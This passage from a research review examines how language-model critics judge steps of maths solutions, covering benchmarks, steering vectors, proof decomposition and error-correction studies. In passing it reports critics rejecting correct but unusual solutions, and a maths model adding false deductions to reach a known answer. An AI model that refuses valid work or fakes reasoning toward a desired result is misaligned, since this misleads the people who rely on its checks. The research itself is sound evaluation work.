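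Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance and a lenient critic, approved 63% of the wrong steps. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomials are equal at one point, then matched their coefficients as if they were equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the generalisation. It also approved a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that was split into cases but left one out. To catch either error, a critic would have to check whether the argument covers everything it claims to cover, because checking the arithmetic would not reveal the problem.

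### How strict labels change the picture

Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. Its 158 wrong solutions each have one first error, and the other 622 wrong steps, 80% of all wrong steps, come later. A critic that caught every first error but approved every later wrong step would have a TNR of 20%. It would also be failing to follow the prompt, which tells critics to reject steps that build on an error.

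The solution-level rates avoid this problem, since one rejected step is enough to fail a solution. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 56% of the wrong steps but 41% of the wrong solutions, so its step-level rate somewhat overstates how often it misses a mistake altogether. Llama-3.3-70B approved 90% of the wrong steps and 84% of the wrong solutions, so the labelling rule does not explain its leniency.

However, a critic can reject a wrong solution for reasons unrelated to the real error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is the clearest case. Its balanced F1 for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Much of that fall came from mistaken rejections rather than leniency. The PRM approved 78% of the wrong steps but only 22% of the wrong solutions. It found the first error in 28% of the wrong solutions and rejected the remaining 50% at a different step. It also rejected 44% of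 the correct solutions.

The two scores also come from different tests. ProcessBench includes grade-school problems and solutions by weaker models, while Hard2Verify has harder problems, solutions by stronger models and a stricter standard of justification. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. The Hard2Verify score is also less precise. Pandit and colleagues chose each PRM's threshold using 100 of the benchmark's own solutions, and the percentages for the Qwen PRMs are consistent with a test on only 18 correct and 82 wrong solutions. Approving two more or two fewer of those 18 would change the balanced F1 by two or three points, which is small compared with the 41-point fall.

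Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejected 31% of the wrong steps on PRMBench and 28% on Hard2Verify, even though the two benchmarks contain very different errors. The similarity could be a coincidence, since the labels, problems and thresholds also differ. Still, it makes it less likely that the PRM's low rejection rate on PRMBench is due to GPT-4o's artificial errors.

### The wording of the question and the age of the models

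A critic can seem lenient or strict depending on what the prompt asks for. Besides asking directly for the first error, Pandit and colleagues derived it from the step-level verdicts. They published only the balanced scores for this comparison, but the formula above recovers the rates:

| | TPR, direct question | TNR, direct question | TPR, judging every step | TNR, judging every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
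| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 53% | 81% | 51% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 88% | 30% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 43% | 10% | 90% | 6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects fewer correct solutions when it judges every step, but it finds no more errors. Judging every step makes Seed-OSS-36B more lenient. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rejects most of the correct solutions when asked directly, but only a tenth of them when it judges every step, so its over-rejection depends on the prompt. A published rate may not hold under another prompt, and the researchers recommend testing each verifier with both prompts.

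Longer reasoning before the verdict helped more consistently. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its step-level balanced F1 from 60% to 71%, and gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 also improved. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 low-effort runs of gpt-oss-20B made hardly any difference.

The verifiers in the original Hard2Verify, ProcessBench and PRMBench comparisons all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't describe the frontier models of late 2026. Barkallah and colleagues tested a 2026 model, GPT-5.4 mini, on Hard2Verify with the benchmark's own prompt. It found around 90% of the wrong steps when a step counted as wrong if any of eight runs rejected it. In a single run each, GPT-5 found 79% and GPT-5-Mini found 67%.

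Pooled results aren't comparable with single-run results. If the eight runs were independent, each would need to catch only 25% of the wrong steps for the group to catch 90%. Real runs tend to miss the same errors, so the rate for a single run is probably higher than 25%, but it could be above or below GPT-5-Mini's. Pooling also adds false rejections. The pooled result does show that a small 2026 model can find most of the errors in these solutions, at least when several runs are combined.

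### Correct work that verifiers reject

Some small models reject nearly every solution. In ProcessBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 2 of the 241 correct Omni-MATH solutions (0.8%). It also correctly located the first error in 32.0% of the wrong solutions, a higher TNR than the much larger Llama-3.3-70B's 28.2%. A critic that always blames some step will sometimes be right, especially since first errors tend to come early in a solution. A high TNR alone therefore doesn't show that a verifier is good at finding errors.

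More capable models can reject correct solutions that look unfamiliar. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) tested this with simple linear equations, where a program can check every step exactly. A standard solution of 4x + 7 = 2x − 5 moves 2x to the left, then 7 to the right, and arrives at x = −6. An unusual solution might first double both sides, which is unnecessary but valid, to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, and then solve as usual.

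Three open reasoning models judged 360 correct solutions in standard form and 360 with unusual steps. They rejected few of the standard ones and most of the unusual ones:

| | Rejected, standard form | Rejected, unusual form |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

The models were no better at catching errors in solutions written in an unusual form. Among wrong solutions, gpt-oss-20B approved about 2% of those in standard form and 28% of those in unusual form. In unusual form, it approved wrong solutions slightly more often than correct ones (24%), and Qwen3-14B approved 29% of wrong solutions and 16% of correct ones. Mazdarani and Toxtli call this template sensitivity, meaning that a model compares a solution with a familiar pattern instead of checking whether each step follows.

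A third of the unusual solutions square both sides of the equation or multiply them by an expression containing x. These operations can introduce false roots, so a cautious grader might object to them, even though the solutions check each root against the original equation. Excluding this third, the models must still have rejected at least 63% to 78% of the remaining correct solutions. Some of these rejections may be formatting failures, because the models' answers count as mistakes when their format is unreadable.

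These results seem to conflict with the olympiad benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-20B passed 90% of the correct solutions, which are to problems far harder than a linear equation. PRMBench includes 165 sets of steps that solve a problem correctly by a different route, and GPT-4o scored 99.2 on them. But lenient verifiers do well on that part whether or not they understand the alternative route, because it contains no errors. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B scored 99.8 there, although it approves 87% of the wrong steps elsewhere in the benchmark. Other language models wrote the olympiad solutions, so those solutions might also look more natural to a model than an equation with a pointless detour.

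The measured over-rejection also depends on which of the model's answers is counted. Mazdarani and Toxtli asked each model whether the whole solution was valid and, separately, which step was the first wrong one, then took the majority vote on each question over seven runs. For gpt-oss-20B, the majority vote on the correct but unusual solutions was wrongly "invalid" in 81% of cases and correctly "no wrong step" in 96%. At least 77% of these solutions must therefore have received both verdicts.

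## Interventions on the critic and what they reveal about its verdicts

Benchmarks measure how often a critic approves wrong steps, but they don't explain why. The critic may be unable to find the error, or it may be able to find it and still approve the step. The second case does occur, since the same critic can find an error in one run and miss it in the next. To investigate the causes, researchers have changed a critic's internal state, its way of checking, or the text it reads, and compared the verdicts.

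### A lean towards approval before the check

Zhou and colleagues began with failed critiques by Qwen3-8B, such as the one that accepted x + 44 as the number of bandages left. Another critique repeated the solution's algebra and approved the resulting equation, a⁴ − 152a² + 196 = 0, although the coefficient of a² should be −197. These critiques seemed to justify a verdict that was already set, so the researchers suspected that the model leaned towards approval before it wrote anything about the step.

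They looked for this lean in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers, one for each piece of text at each layer of the network, from which the model calculates what to write next. A critique usually has one paragraph per step, separated by blank lines. The hidden state at a blank line comes just before the critique of the next step, so it could reveal a lean that exists by then.

The researchers measured the lean in four stages:

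1. They took 500 wrong solutions from ActPRM, a dataset with automatically generated step labels, and had the critic write 16 critiques of each.
2. They kept only the solutions for which at least one critique approved every step and at least one found the first error.
3. In these critiques, they located the paragraph about the wrong step and recorded the hidden state at the blank line before it.
4. They averaged the states that preceded correct rejections (TR) and those that preceded false approvals (FA), then subtracted one average from the other.

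$$d_{\text{strict}} = \bar{h}_{\text{TR}} - \bar{h}_{\text{FA}}$$

Both averages come from the same solutions, so the difference shouldn't mainly reflect which problems are hard. The researchers then added this vector at every blank line while the critic wrote new critiques:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{h + \alpha d}{\lVert h + \alpha d \rVert}$$

Here h is the original hidden state, d is the vector and α is the strength of the intervention. The formula changes the direction of the hidden state but keeps its length. The researchers also built a lenient vector from 500 correct solutions by subtracting the average state before false rejections from the average state before correct approvals.

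Both vectors were tested with Qwen3-8B on the MATH part of ProcessBench, at five strengths and at every fourth layer. At the best setting, the strict vector led the critic to approve 33.3% fewer wrong solutions. The lenient vector led it to reject 56.5% fewer correct solutions. Both effects were strongest around layer 22 of 36.

The critiques changed too. With the strict vector, the model calculated in its critique of the bandage problem that −16 + 100 is 84 and gave the correct result, x + 59. The vector contains no information about bandages, so the model must have been able to do this sum already, and its original approval was a failure to check.

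The experiment supports the idea that a critic can tend toward one verdict before it writes its check. But the critic has processed the whole solution by then, so the vector could reflect whether it has detected an error rather than its leniency.

The strict vector also makes the critic reject more correct solutions, so it probably works partly by making the critic more willing to reject. It may make the critic recalculate more often too, but that alone should leave correct solutions passing about as often as before.

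Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random vectors of the same size, but the strict and lenient vectors have opposite effects, which would be unlikely if any disturbance at the blank lines had the same result. More seriously, two thirds of the false approvals remained even at the best setting. The vector also comes only from solutions whose error the critic found at least once in 16 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors that a critic never finds.

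### Choosing when to be strict

With the strict vector added to every critique, the critic finds more errors but also makes more false rejections. The lenient vector has the reverse effect. A stricter prompt can involve the same trade-off. When Zhou and colleagues told Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to be "as critical as possible", its true negative rate (TNR) on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 22.2%, but its true positive rate (TPR) fell from 96.4% to 76.7%.

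Their method, VerifySteer, eases the trade-off by choosing a vector for each solution. Before the critic writes anything, a small neural network called a probe uses the hidden states for the problem and solution to estimate the probability that the solution is correct. VerifySteer adds the strict vector if the estimate is at most 0.5 or 0.6, depending on the model. It adds the lenient vector if the estimate is at least 0.7, and neither vector for estimates in between. It also skips blank lines where the hidden state already points far enough in the chosen direction.

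The table compares VerifySteer with a single critique and with self-consistency, a majority vote over several critiques. The first two critics are prompted to be strict. FARE-20B, a critic trained from gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 million examples, uses its own prompt. The ProcessBench rates are averages over the benchmark's four parts, and compute is in trillions of operations per solution.

| | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Compute |
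|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench** | | | | |
| Single critique | 60.5% | 16.0% | 25.1% | 3.2 |
| Vote of four | 67.8% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 12.7 |
| VerifySteer | 68.8% | 19.1% | 29.7% | 3.5 |
| **Qwen3-8B with thinking, Hard2Verify** | | | | |
| Single critique | 78.6% | 18.0% | 29.1% | 69.6 |
| Vote of eight | 92.1% | 18.8% | 31.2% | 545.2 |
| VerifySteer | 76.2% | 21.5% | 33.4% | 77.7 |
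| **FARE-20B, Hard2Verify** | | | | |
| Single critique | 76.2% | 28.5% | 41.5% | 7.7 |
| Vote of eight | 87.3% | 28.3% | 42.7% | 62.1 |
| VerifySteer | 81.0% | 37.3% | 51.1% | 9.9 |

With Qwen3-1.7B, VerifySteer beats the vote by 3.7 points of balanced F1 and improves both rates, although the critic still fails to locate about 81% of first errors. With the larger Qwen3-8B on ProcessBench, VerifySteer only matches the vote (72.3% against 72.2%). In both cases, it uses about a quarter of the vote's compute.

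The 2.2-point gain over voting on Hard2Verify is less clear. VerifySteer finds the first error in about four more of the benchmark's 158 wrong solutions than the vote of eight does, but it passes about seven fewer of the 42 correct ones. Balanced F1 rises because it depends mostly on the lower of the two success rates, while balanced accuracy falls from about 55% to 49%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss an error compared with rejecting a correct solution.

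The result is stronger for FARE-20B, where VerifySteer finds 14 more first errors and passes two more correct solutions than a single critique does. Evidently, the model was still somewhat lenient after training on millions of examples, and adjusting its hidden states could reduce that leniency.

Zhou and colleagues describe VerifySteer as training-free because the critic's weights don't change. But the probe was trained on labelled solutions (7,152 for ProcessBench), so it is itself a small trained verifier. Some of the gain may come from the probe's ability to recognise wrong solutions. Without the probe, the critic wrongly rejected many more correct solutions when detecting errors. The researchers also chose which layers to change using results on GSM8K, one of the four parts of ProcessBench, so the ProcessBench gains may be slightly overstated.

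### Solving again or looking for a contradiction

A critic can check the pen solution from earlier by solving the problem again, which gives £150 instead of £146. It can also start from the answer and look for a contradiction. If the shop took £146, it sold 73 pens. With the 9 it gave away, that makes 82, but the boxes held 84.

*S$^2$R* (2025) compared two ways for models to check their own answers, rather than individual steps. One was to solve the problem again, and the other was "confirmative verification", which checks the answer from a different angle without re-solving. Re-solving had higher overall accuracy but a marked bias towards approval, while confirmative verification was more balanced. Models also tended to re-solve the problem even when the prompt told them not to, so they may default to the more lenient method.

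Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, report the same pattern for models that answer questions about images. Direct derivation was more accurate than proof by contradiction but leaned towards approval. This confirmation is weak because they give no figures for the comparison and describe it in almost the same terms as the earlier study. Their appendix also describes three different image benchmarks as the same collection of video pairs, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's details.

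Re-solving can be both more accurate and more lenient than searching for contradictions, because wrongly accepted answers have little effect on accuracy when most answers are correct. Suppose 80% of answers are correct. If re-solving accepts 98% of the correct answers (its TPR) and rejects 40% of the incorrect ones (its TNR), its accuracy is 86%. A search for contradictions with a TPR of 85% and a TNR of 70% has an accuracy of 82%.

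Both studies suggest that re-solving is lenient because the existing solution influences the new attempt. A model that has just read "84 − 9 = 73" might copy the 73. But a model judging its own answer might also repeat its mistake without that influence, because it solves the problem in the same way. Hiding the first solution during the second attempt would help separate these explanations. Looking for a contradiction partly avoids both problems because it involves different calculations.

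### Checking a proof in separate parts

Some errors are hard to see because they depend on a statement much earlier in a proof. Barkallah and colleagues give an example from a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The solution first shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

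The Pseudo-Formalization method has a language model rewrite a proof as modules, each of which states its premises, conclusion and the argument between them. The prompt forbids the model to repair the proof, because a silent correction would hide the error from the critic. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the results it cites are true. In the olympiad example, the earlier result appeared beside the lemma that misused it, and the critic caught the mismatch.

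Another call, the calibrator, checks the reported errors against the original proof and decides which are genuine. The researchers repeat the process and reject the proof if any run results in a rejection.

They also prove that checking a module can require much less text than checking the whole proof. Suppose each module's premises, conclusion and argument have at most L characters, and a module can inherit premises from at most D levels above it. A module can cite at most L others, because every citation takes at least one character. The text needed for one check is then at most a constant times

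$$L\,(L + D + 1),$$

however long the whole proof is. This limits the amount a critic has to read but doesn't prove that it will find more errors. For that, Barkallah and colleagues rely on separate evidence that language models perform worse on longer inputs.

They measure results by precision and recall, with errors as the positive class. Recall is the share of real errors that the verifier finds, so low recall indicates leniency. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Their most direct comparison uses 16 research-level proofs, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 checked them once with each method:

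| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the original proof | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Pseudo-Formalization | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Pseudo-Formalization found about 16 of the errors, compared with 13 for the ordinary check, and didn't have a larger share of false alarms. More runs raised its recall to 0.71 but hardly changed the ordinary check's. A difference of three errors is small, though, and only three of the 16 proofs were correct. GPT-5.5 also extracted the errors from the referees' reports and decided which of the verifiers' findings matched them.

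After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify, Pseudo-Formalization and the ordinary check both found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Pseudo-Formalization falsely flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The researchers also tested both methods on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed 109 errors. Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the ordinary check, but both missed roughly 40% even after eight runs. Precision is hard to judge on these papers because some apparent false alarms may be real errors that the authors never disclosed.

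On Hard2Verify, having the critic judge one step per call without rewriting the proof made it more lenient. GPT-5.4 mini saw the whole solution in each call, but needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the ordinary check found in one call. One likely reason is that most wrong steps in this benchmark follow from earlier mistakes. If step 7 relies on a mistake in step 3, a critic judging only step 7 has to find that mistake again before it can reject the step.

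A single call that read the rewritten proof did better than the ordinary check, though worse than the full method, so rewriting helped even without separate checks. The calibrator was essential, because treating every error found in a module as genuine gave worse results than the ordinary check. The rewriting had introduced some of these errors. The calibrator could also report errors that the separate checks had missed. The full method's advantage therefore comes from a clearer proof and a second review, as well as from smaller checks.

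### Whether fluent wording causes approval

If rewriting a proof can expose an error, polished writing might also hide one. A proper test would keep the mistake the same and change only its wording. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, but they tested whole answers instead of steps.

Researchers had three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judge answers in two ways. In one, the rater saw only the question and the final answer, and could think briefly. In the other, it also saw the written solution but had to reply "yes" or "no" at once. The most useful cases are wrong answers that a rater approved without seeing the solution. The researchers measured how often the raters rejected these answers when they saw it.

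A small language model then rewrote the solutions in three styles. One was formal and professional, one had numbered steps, and one was shorter and simpler. The instructions were to keep the reasoning and final answer the same. The table shows the share of these wrong answers that the raters rejected, depending on the style of the solution:

| Policy | Original | Professional | Numbered | Simplified |
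|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM8K** | | | | |
| Llama3.1-8B | 56% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 42% | 35% | 36% | 33% |
| OLMo2-7B | 52% | 44% | 41% | 35% |
| **MATH-500** | | | | |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 67% | 64% |
| OLMo2-7B | 68% | 64% | 72% | 66% |

Every kind of rewriting made the raters more lenient towards these answers on GSM8K, but the effects on MATH-500 were smaller and went in both directions. The professional style made raters stricter towards Llama3.1-8B's solutions on MATH-500, so polish alone does not explain approval.

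The rewriting may also have changed more than the style. The instructions for numbered steps told the model to write out any skipped calculations, which could expose an error or introduce a new one. The simplified version removed repetition, which can reveal a mistake when the same quantity appears with two different values.

The rates for wrong answers are also uncertain, because these policies get most GSM8K problems right and so produce few wrong answers. For Tulu3.1-8B's original GSM8K solutions, the study reports rejection rates of 42%, 51% and 66% in three analyses. The effect of each rewriting is smaller than the gap between the lowest and highest of these rates. Comparing each solution with its own rewritten version should remove some of the noise, but the size of the effects remains uncertain.

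Zhu and colleagues also suggest that fluency explains the effects of developers' preference training, which shows a model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to write the preferred one. For Tulu3.1-8B on GSM8K, this training reduced the rejection rate for the same type of wrong answer from 72% to 60%. Raters also became more likely to approve correct answers that they had rejected without seeing the solution. This second change occurred in all eight comparisons, across two model families and four benchmarks.

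More convincing writing could explain both changes. But the training also raised the policy's accuracy on GSM8K from 66% to 82%, so its remaining mistakes were on different, and probably harder, problems. Raters may have missed more of these mistakes because they were harder to find.

The researchers also rewrote the answers in which the policy had least confidence so that they sounded uncertain, and varied how many they rewrote. Rewriting every answer usually worked about as well as rewriting only the least confident ones, and neither helped much. The score was an average over correct and wrong answers, so a doubtful tone could have made raters reject more of both without changing it.

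Adding information had a more consistent effect. In another test, the rewriting model compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out possible errors. Raters then rejected 7 to 18 percentage points more of the wrong GSM8K answers they had approved without seeing a solution, and 6 to 11 points more on MATH-500. Raters can therefore use a warning about an error, but this result doesn't show that the original wording had caused them to miss it.

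None of these experiments isolates the effect of fluency on a critic that checks steps. Mazdarani and Toxtli used unusual equations to show that a solution's form can affect a verdict, but they changed the mathematical steps as well as the presentation. A cleaner test would give a critic polished and clumsy versions of the incorrect step "84 − 9 = 73" and let it write out its check. Zhu and colleagues' raters had to answer immediately after reading the solution, so a critic with room to recalculate might be less sensitive to style.

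## Experiments that separate finding an error from correcting it

A critic that approves a wrong step may be unable to produce the right one, or it may be able to produce it and still fail to detect the error. One way to tell these cases apart is to show the model where the error is and test whether it can fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, which later papers often cite for the claim in its title.

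### The source of the claim

Tyen and colleagues built the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset from 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn. The problems come from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and closing a sequence of brackets. For the first four tasks, at least three annotators without special expertise marked the first error in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the bracket solutions. The locations of the errors are therefore much less in doubt than in olympiad proofs.

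Five models had to name the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. One prompt asked for a single answer about the whole solution, another asked for a yes or no on each step, and a third had the model reason in writing about each step. GPT-4 did best, averaging 53% with the yes-or-no prompt, but its results depended heavily on the task and the prompt. With written reasoning, it scored 91% on the swapped-objects task and 10% on logical deduction.

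Some of these failures look like leniency. When PaLM 2 judged whole solutions, it passed all the error-free ones in four tasks and 84% in arithmetic, but it located the error in at most 6% of the faulty ones. It was stricter when it reasoned in writing about each step, but it passed only 19% to 50% of the error-free solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call to a model gives it another chance to report an error, whether or not there is one.

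They tested correction by a method called backtracking:

1. PaLM 2 writes a solution.
2. The researchers remove the first wrong step and everything after it.
3. PaLM 2 writes the step again, with some randomness, until it differs from the removed one or eight attempts have failed.
4. PaLM 2 completes the solution from the new step.

As a control, they repeated this from randomly chosen steps. The table shows how many wrong answers became right, next to how often PaLM 2 located the errors itself. "Best prompt" means the one of the three prompts with which PaLM 2 found the most errors on that task.

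| | Errors found, whole solution | Errors found, best prompt | Answers corrected, true location | Answers corrected, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 0.4% | 11.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Swapped objects | 5.4% | 56.9% | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 4.8% | 36.7% | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 5.9% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Brackets | 0.4% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 5.2% |

On average, giving the model the true error location led to a correct answer in 28% of cases, compared with 14% for a random location, so knowing where the error is clearly helps. But the phrase "can correct them" somewhat overstates this result, because the model still gets most of these answers wrong even with the true location.

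The contrast between finding and correcting also depends on the prompt. PaLM 2 looks far worse at finding errors when it judges the whole solution at once. With the best prompt for each task, it found errors about as often as it corrected them, or more often, on every task except word sorting. This comparison is rough because the best prompt was chosen after the results were known, and because it leaves out the correct solutions that a stricter prompt rejects. The finding rates also cover all solutions with a wrong step, while the correction rates cover those with a wrong answer.

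### Why the two scores are hard to compare

A model gets credit for finding an error only if it names the exact step, but it gets credit for a correction whenever the final answer is right. If the first error in a ten-step solution is in step 6, a model that picks step 4 gets no credit for finding it, but restarting from step 4 would remove the error just as well. This is one reason random locations worked as often as they did.

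Supplying the true location also removes most of the difficulty. Bracket solutions average about 25 steps, so a critic has to consider about 25 possible locations, plus the possibility that there is no error. In the correction test, the researchers have already established that there is an error and where it is. They have also removed the wrong step, so PaLM 2 only has to continue a correct partial solution, as it does whenever it solves a problem. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, therefore call the success of this kind of correction "perhaps unsurprising".

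Backtracking can also do harm when a solution contains a wrong step but ends in the right answer, because rewriting that step can lead to a wrong answer. On the swapped-objects task, this happened to three of the 45 solutions with right answers. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a policy with 50% accuracy on this task would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% accuracy would drop to 92.8%.

In simulations, the gains from backtracking exceeded the losses on most tasks once about 60–70% of the error locations were right. The researchers also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find errors, each time training it on four of the tasks and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger model's whole-solution judgements on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was only between 6% and 38%.

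### Judging, critiquing and revising whole answers

An earlier OpenAI study had measured related gaps on a common scale. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained the same models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw. They then compared three quantities:

- the average quality of one answer
- the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by the model's own judgement
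- the quality of the better of two answers, as chosen by how serious the flaws in the model's critiques were

All three measure the quality of the resulting answer, which avoids the mismatch in the later experiment. Using the models' judgements to choose an answer generally gave a better result than taking a single answer, so the judgements carried some information about which answers were flawed. For summaries, judgements also worked better than critiques, which suggests that the models could sometimes detect a bad summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. This gap didn't shrink in larger models.

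For adding six-digit numbers, by contrast, choosing by critique worked better than choosing by a plain judgement. Each critique had to name a wrong digit and give its correct value. But a program checked every critique and ignored false ones, which gave critiques an advantage over the judgements. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gaps depend on the task.

Models can become less accurate when they revise their answers without outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, accuracy rose to 97.5%.

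Leniency can't explain this fall, because a critic that approved everything would have left accuracy at 95.5%. GPT-4 must have replaced at least 13 correct answers with wrong ones. It may have rejected correct work or made a new mistake when it answered again. Stopping once the answer is right prevents both problems. It also reveals to the model which answers still need correcting, and GPT-4 then fixed four of its nine wrong answers.

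How far accuracy falls also depends on the prompt. After one round of review, Llama-2, an open model from Meta, dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% with the default prompt, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify its answer and explain. GPT-4 Turbo lost half a point with the second prompt, which is one problem out of 200.

### Showing the model a correct solution

If critics miss errors because they can't solve the problem, a correct solution should help them. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on wrong solutions from two datasets. VtG has 1,002 student attempts at grade-school problems, and PRM800K's test set has 2,077 solutions to harder ones. Six models had to identify the first wrong step given the problem and the wrong solution, either alone, with the reference solution, or with a corrected version of the student's work. The model being tested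 wrote the corrected version itself, using the reference solution and staying as close as possible to the student's method.

| | VtG, alone | VtG, reference | VtG, corrected version | PRM800K, alone | PRM800K, reference | PRM800K, corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% | 19.6% | 24.1% | 33.0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% | 24.5% | 34.2% | 38.4% |
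| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% | 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 42.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% | 21.9% | 28.5% | 21.5% |

Providing the reference solution raised the first five models' scores by between 4 and 15 points. Even with it, they named the wrong step in more than a third of the VtG solutions and at least half of the PRM800K ones. Every solution contained an error and the prompt asked the models to locate it, so these results measure failures to locate errors, not how often the models would have approved the solutions.

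A reference solution may be hard to use because it solves the problem differently from the student. In one example, the student takes six steps and uses an unknown x, while the reference takes three steps without x. The corrected version follows the student's steps, so the model can compare the two step by step. Using the corrected version helped most models, especially on the harder problems. This reverses the order in the original claim, since the model first corrects the solution and then uses the correction to find the error.

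Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised in solving mathematical problems, often left the student's first error in the corrected version, then added false deductions to reach the known answer. In one case, it could get the same step right when it solved the problem on its own. Methods that train critics on critiques written with access to a reference solution need to avoid the same failure.

Srivatsa and colleagues also found only a weak association, across problems, between solving a problem and locating the error in a solution to it. This is consistent with the Hard2Verify result that models with more mathematical ability tend to be better critics, because that result comes from comparing models. Most of the models also solve nearly all grade-school problems, so there is little variation in solving success to associate with locating errors.

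The type of error also mattered. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred, perhaps because the steps that follow a misreading can be valid. The models did not show this tendency with calculation errors.

### Correcting errors without detecting them

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three models on their own wrong solutions to 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Each model first judged whether its solution was correct. In separate tests, it tried to correct the solution without help, with a suggested error location, and in up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

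| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 168 | 148 | 30 |
| Judged incorrect | 81.5% | 10.1% | 56.7% |
| Corrected without help | 26.8% | 29.1% | 16.7% |
| Corrected with a suggested location | 15.5% | 12.8% | 26.7% |
| Corrected over three rounds | 67.9% | 60.8% | 20.0% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its wrong solutions but corrected 43. When asked for a verdict, it had therefore failed to reject at least 28 of the solutions it corrected. It probably solved these problems again and happened to get them right, which does not require identifying the original error. The correction prompt also included an instruction to check each step carefully, so the model might have detected more errors than it did when giving a verdict.

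GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the opposite pattern, detecting many errors but correcting few. But Li gave the models only wrong solutions, so the 81.5% detection rate could reflect either skill at finding errors or a habit of rejecting solutions.

The suggested locations came from the models themselves, and Li didn't check them against human labels. A wrong location can lead a model to revise the wrong step, so the lower correction rates for two of the models don't conflict with Tyen and colleagues' results. DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight solutions with the suggestions and five without, although Li writes that the suggestions hurt all three models.

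Li's main conclusion is that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct. The evidence is weak because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and the confidence intervals for all three models overlap. The models were also old by January 2026 (GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from early 2024), so the eightfold difference in detection shows how much models can differ, but not how current ones perform.

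### Computing a result without using it in the check

In the simplest cases, researchers can look inside a model to see why it approves a wrong calculation that it could do correctly. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models short solutions with one addition, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models had to label each solution valid or invalid immediately. When the two totals differed, as they do here, most of the models usually detected the error.

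The four models did much worse when the same wrong number appeared twice, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The researchers paired each such solution with a correct one, and Qwen2.5-1.5B judged only about 12% of the pairs correctly, mostly because it accepted the wrong solutions. All four models could complete the sum correctly every time. The pen solution contains this kind of error, because 73 appears as both the result of the subtraction and the number of pens for sale.

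Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the verdicts to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between places in the text. These heads respond to whether the two written numbers match. They ran a model on a solution with matching wrong numbers, but replaced the activity of six such heads with activity from a solution whose numbers didn't match. This changed many of the verdicts, so the heads influence the verdict.

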